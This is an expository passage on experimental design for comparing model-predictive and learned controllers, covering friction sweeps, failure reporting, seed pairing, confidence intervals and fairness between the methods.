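The solver could originally run up to 4,000 iterations per command. With a limit of 100 on the Raspberry Pi, no command was late and all four versions completed the flight in all three repeats. If the solver stopped without an acceptable answer, an LQR controller supplied the command. The delay experiment covered a single manoeuvre, and the replayed delays could not respond to the new flight path, so the results do not transfer directly to other machines. A friction test should record computing times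 at every friction value, because a hard recovery may need both a quick command and a long calculation.

Dao and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist of what such comparisons should report:

- the tuning budget, search ranges and data used to select the settings
- the future reference information available to each controller
- completion and failure counts, with exact intervals, before accuracy
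- the rule for accepting a solver's answer, and how often the fallback controller takes over
- variation in the forces and torques that the motors actually apply
- the fallback policy, and how it behaves when the motors have little power to spare
- the distribution of computing times, and what happens to late commands
- the motor model in the plant and in the controller's predictions

A comparison with reinforcement learning should add the number of training seeds, the amount of simulated experience and the parameter ranges used in training.

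### The friction sweep

The joint test should include friction both below and above nominal, since lower friction can cause overshoot and oscillation. For example, if the designers of both controllers know only that friction may be between 0.7 and 2 times nominal, the sweep can include values inside and outside that range.

| Test set | Viscous friction | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the range | 0.75, 1, 1.5 and 2 times nominal | None |
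| Outside the range | 0.5, 2.5 and 3 times nominal | None |
| Other single changes | Nominal | More Coulomb friction, doubled inertia or a weaker motor |
| Joint changes | 0.5 to 3 times nominal | Inertia and motor strength vary too |
| Unfamiliar form | Nominal | Friction that rises with load |

Testing simultaneous parameter changes matters because an estimator that does well when only friction changes may fail when the payload changes too, as in the earlier example of the coasting joint.

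The test plant should differ from the MPC model. If the two were identical, MPC with the true coefficient would predict perfectly, which it could never do on a real joint. The test plant could add stiction, motor lag and finer time steps, while the MPC model and the training simulator both use the simpler equation.

Whoever tunes the controllers should not see the results on the last three test sets. Reveron-Fonseca set aside 64 maps, fixed the analysis before looking at them, and used them only once. Dao and colleagues acknowledge that they had inspected their first 50 test cases during earlier development, which is one reason their 50 new cases are valuable.

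The number of different conditions can matter more than the number of runs. The review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) notes that for a claim about unfamiliar objects, the relevant sample size is the number of objects. By the same reasoning, 1,000 runs on one worn joint count as a sample of one for a claim about worn joints in general.

Experimenters should then test the controllers on hardware, because simulated scores did not predict the real results in the double-pendulum competitions. An adjustable brake could raise the joint's friction by a known amount. The experimenters should switch between controllers in random order. Otherwise the joint may be cold for one controller and warm for the other.

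### Measuring failures as well as cost

The main measure at each friction value should be regret, which is the controller's cost minus the lowest possible cost. As in the cart-pendulum experiment, an offline optimiser should recompute that lowest cost for every value, here on the test plant. If a controller achieves a lower cost, the optimiser has missed a better solution and should be run again.

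The report should plot the whole regret curve, with the failure rate and constraint violations below it. A single average over the sweep could hide that one controller works well up to doubled friction and fails completely beyond that. The useful figures for the speed limit are the share of runs that break it and the largest excess.

Averaging only the successful runs can reverse a result. Suppose two controllers attempt the same 50 movements, 35 easy and 15 hard.

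| Controller | Average error, easy runs | Average error, hard runs | Average over completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 degrees | 5.8 degrees | 3.0 degrees |
| B | 2.0 degrees | All 15 failed | 2.0 degrees |

Controller A is better on both kinds of movement, and Controller B has the lower average error only because the hard runs it failed are left out. The report should give the number of failures first, then compare errors on the runs that both controllers completed. It can also include an average that gives every failure the same penalty, chosen in advance.

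The quadrotor study's average error for the original sliding-mode settings, 109.6 centimetres, has the same problem because it excludes two flights that ended early when the drone was more than 10 metres off course. Dao and colleagues report those failures beside the average, so readers know it omits them.

### Seeds, pairing and intervals

A trained policy varies with its random seed, and each run of that policy varies with its starting state and sensor noise. If a study trains $n_s$ policies and tests each one $n_r$ times, the variance of the average score is roughly

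$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{n_s}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{n_s n_r},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation between policies and $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ the standard deviation between runs. Suppose these are 10 and 40 percentage points. With 1,000 runs in total, 5 policies tested 200 times each give a standard error of 4.6 points, while 20 policies tested 50 times each give 2.6. More runs cannot make up for too few policies.

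Reveron-Fonseca calculated that about ten paired seeds would be enough to detect a 10-point difference in final success on the ball-finding task. Scoring each agent only on whether it had learned the task would have required about a hundred, because 76% of the variation in that yes-or-no score was evaluation noise.

A model-predictive controller has no training seed, but its tuning search may be random, so the closest equivalent to training ten policies is to repeat that search ten times. A single search can be misleading, as Dao and colleagues found with their geometric controller. The settings from their search of 24 or more candidates performed best in the single validation flight but did slightly worse in the final test than the settings chosen earlier.

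Both controllers should face the same starting angles, targets, friction values and noise. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their scores and both have variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the average difference over $n$ pairs is

$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}.$$

When paired results have a correlation of 0.9, pairing gives the same precision as ten times as many unpaired runs. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) demonstrates the effect in an economic simulation. From the same 44 runs, the 95% interval for a policy's effect on a measure of wealth inequality was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to 0.018 without it, so only the paired analysis showed a clear reduction.

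Pairing makes the estimate less precise if the two controllers' results are negatively correlated. This could happen if the study pooled all friction values and one controller did badly at low friction while the other did badly at high friction. Analysing each friction value separately would avoid this.

Success rates from small hardware tests are very uncertain. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives the Wilson interval for $k$ successes in $n$ trials, with $\hat p = k/n$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence:

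$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For 8 successes in 10 trials, this becomes

$$\frac{0.992\pm0.314}{1.384},$$

or 0.49 to 0.94. For 10 successes in 10, the interval is 0.72 to 1.00. These intervals overlap widely. If two equally good controllers had two failures between them in 20 trials, both failures would fall on the same controller 47% of the time.

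A controller can complete every trial in a test and still have a meaningful failure rate. With its original settings, the sliding-mode controller completed all 50 flights in the first quadrotor test, a result compatible with a true failure rate of up to 7.1%. It failed twice in the next 50 flights.

According to *RoboLab* (2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, estimating a success rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 trials. Comparing two controllers takes more trials; *Physical AI* gives a figure of about 356 per controller to distinguish success rates of 60% and 70% with 80% power. This figure assumes that trials are independent, but successive runs on one warming joint are not.

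A continuous score can reduce the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a difference that took 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish but only 18 with a continuous score. For the joint, researchers would record the speed error and final angle as well as whether the movement succeeded. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines such scores with sequential testing, in which researchers check the result as trials accumulate and stop once the evidence is sufficient. This requires a test designed for repeated checking, because stopping an ordinary test as soon as it looks significant produces too many false positives.

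The sweep also involves many comparisons, and some will favour one controller by chance. The researchers should choose the main comparison in advance, such as average regret outside the known range in the adaptive condition, and treat the others as exploratory.

### Does equal treatment handicap both methods?

If MPC and a learned policy have to use the same simple model and the same inputs, the comparison may test neither at its best, because the matching may remove the reasons for choosing one over the other. MPC can use a new friction coefficient or speed limit as soon as an engineer enters it. A learned policy can train in a detailed simulator that would be too slow for an MPC solver, and it needs little computing power on the robot.

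The quadrotor study supports part of this objection. Its main evaluation withheld preview from MPC to match the other controllers, even though preview is standard for MPC that follows a moving target. On the new test cases, adding preview reduced the error by about 10 centimetres and made the fallback controller unnecessary.

A fair comparison should give both methods equal access to information but let them use it differently. Both teams would receive the same equations, simulator, recordings, sensor signals and computer. If the MPC solver cannot handle stiction, the results should show that weakness, because it would also matter on a real robot. The same applies if the policy needs retraining when the speed limit changes. But it would be unfair to train the policy with measured stiction and withhold those measurements from the MPC team.

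Methods given equal access may not benefit equally, as with the geometric controller and its eight gains. A fair comparison should preserve this difference.

Someone choosing a controller for a product may prefer an open contest in which each team has the same budget and deadline and can use any method. Such a contest can identify the better complete system, but that system may win because of a better simulator, a better friction estimate or more skilled engineers. Determining the reason requires the four matched conditions.

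Researchers' skill with each method is the hardest thing to equalise. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* warns about designer bias, and people who have spent years on one method will usually tune it better than its rival. To reduce this bias, specialists in each method can prepare their own controller, and someone outside both teams can run the sealed tests.
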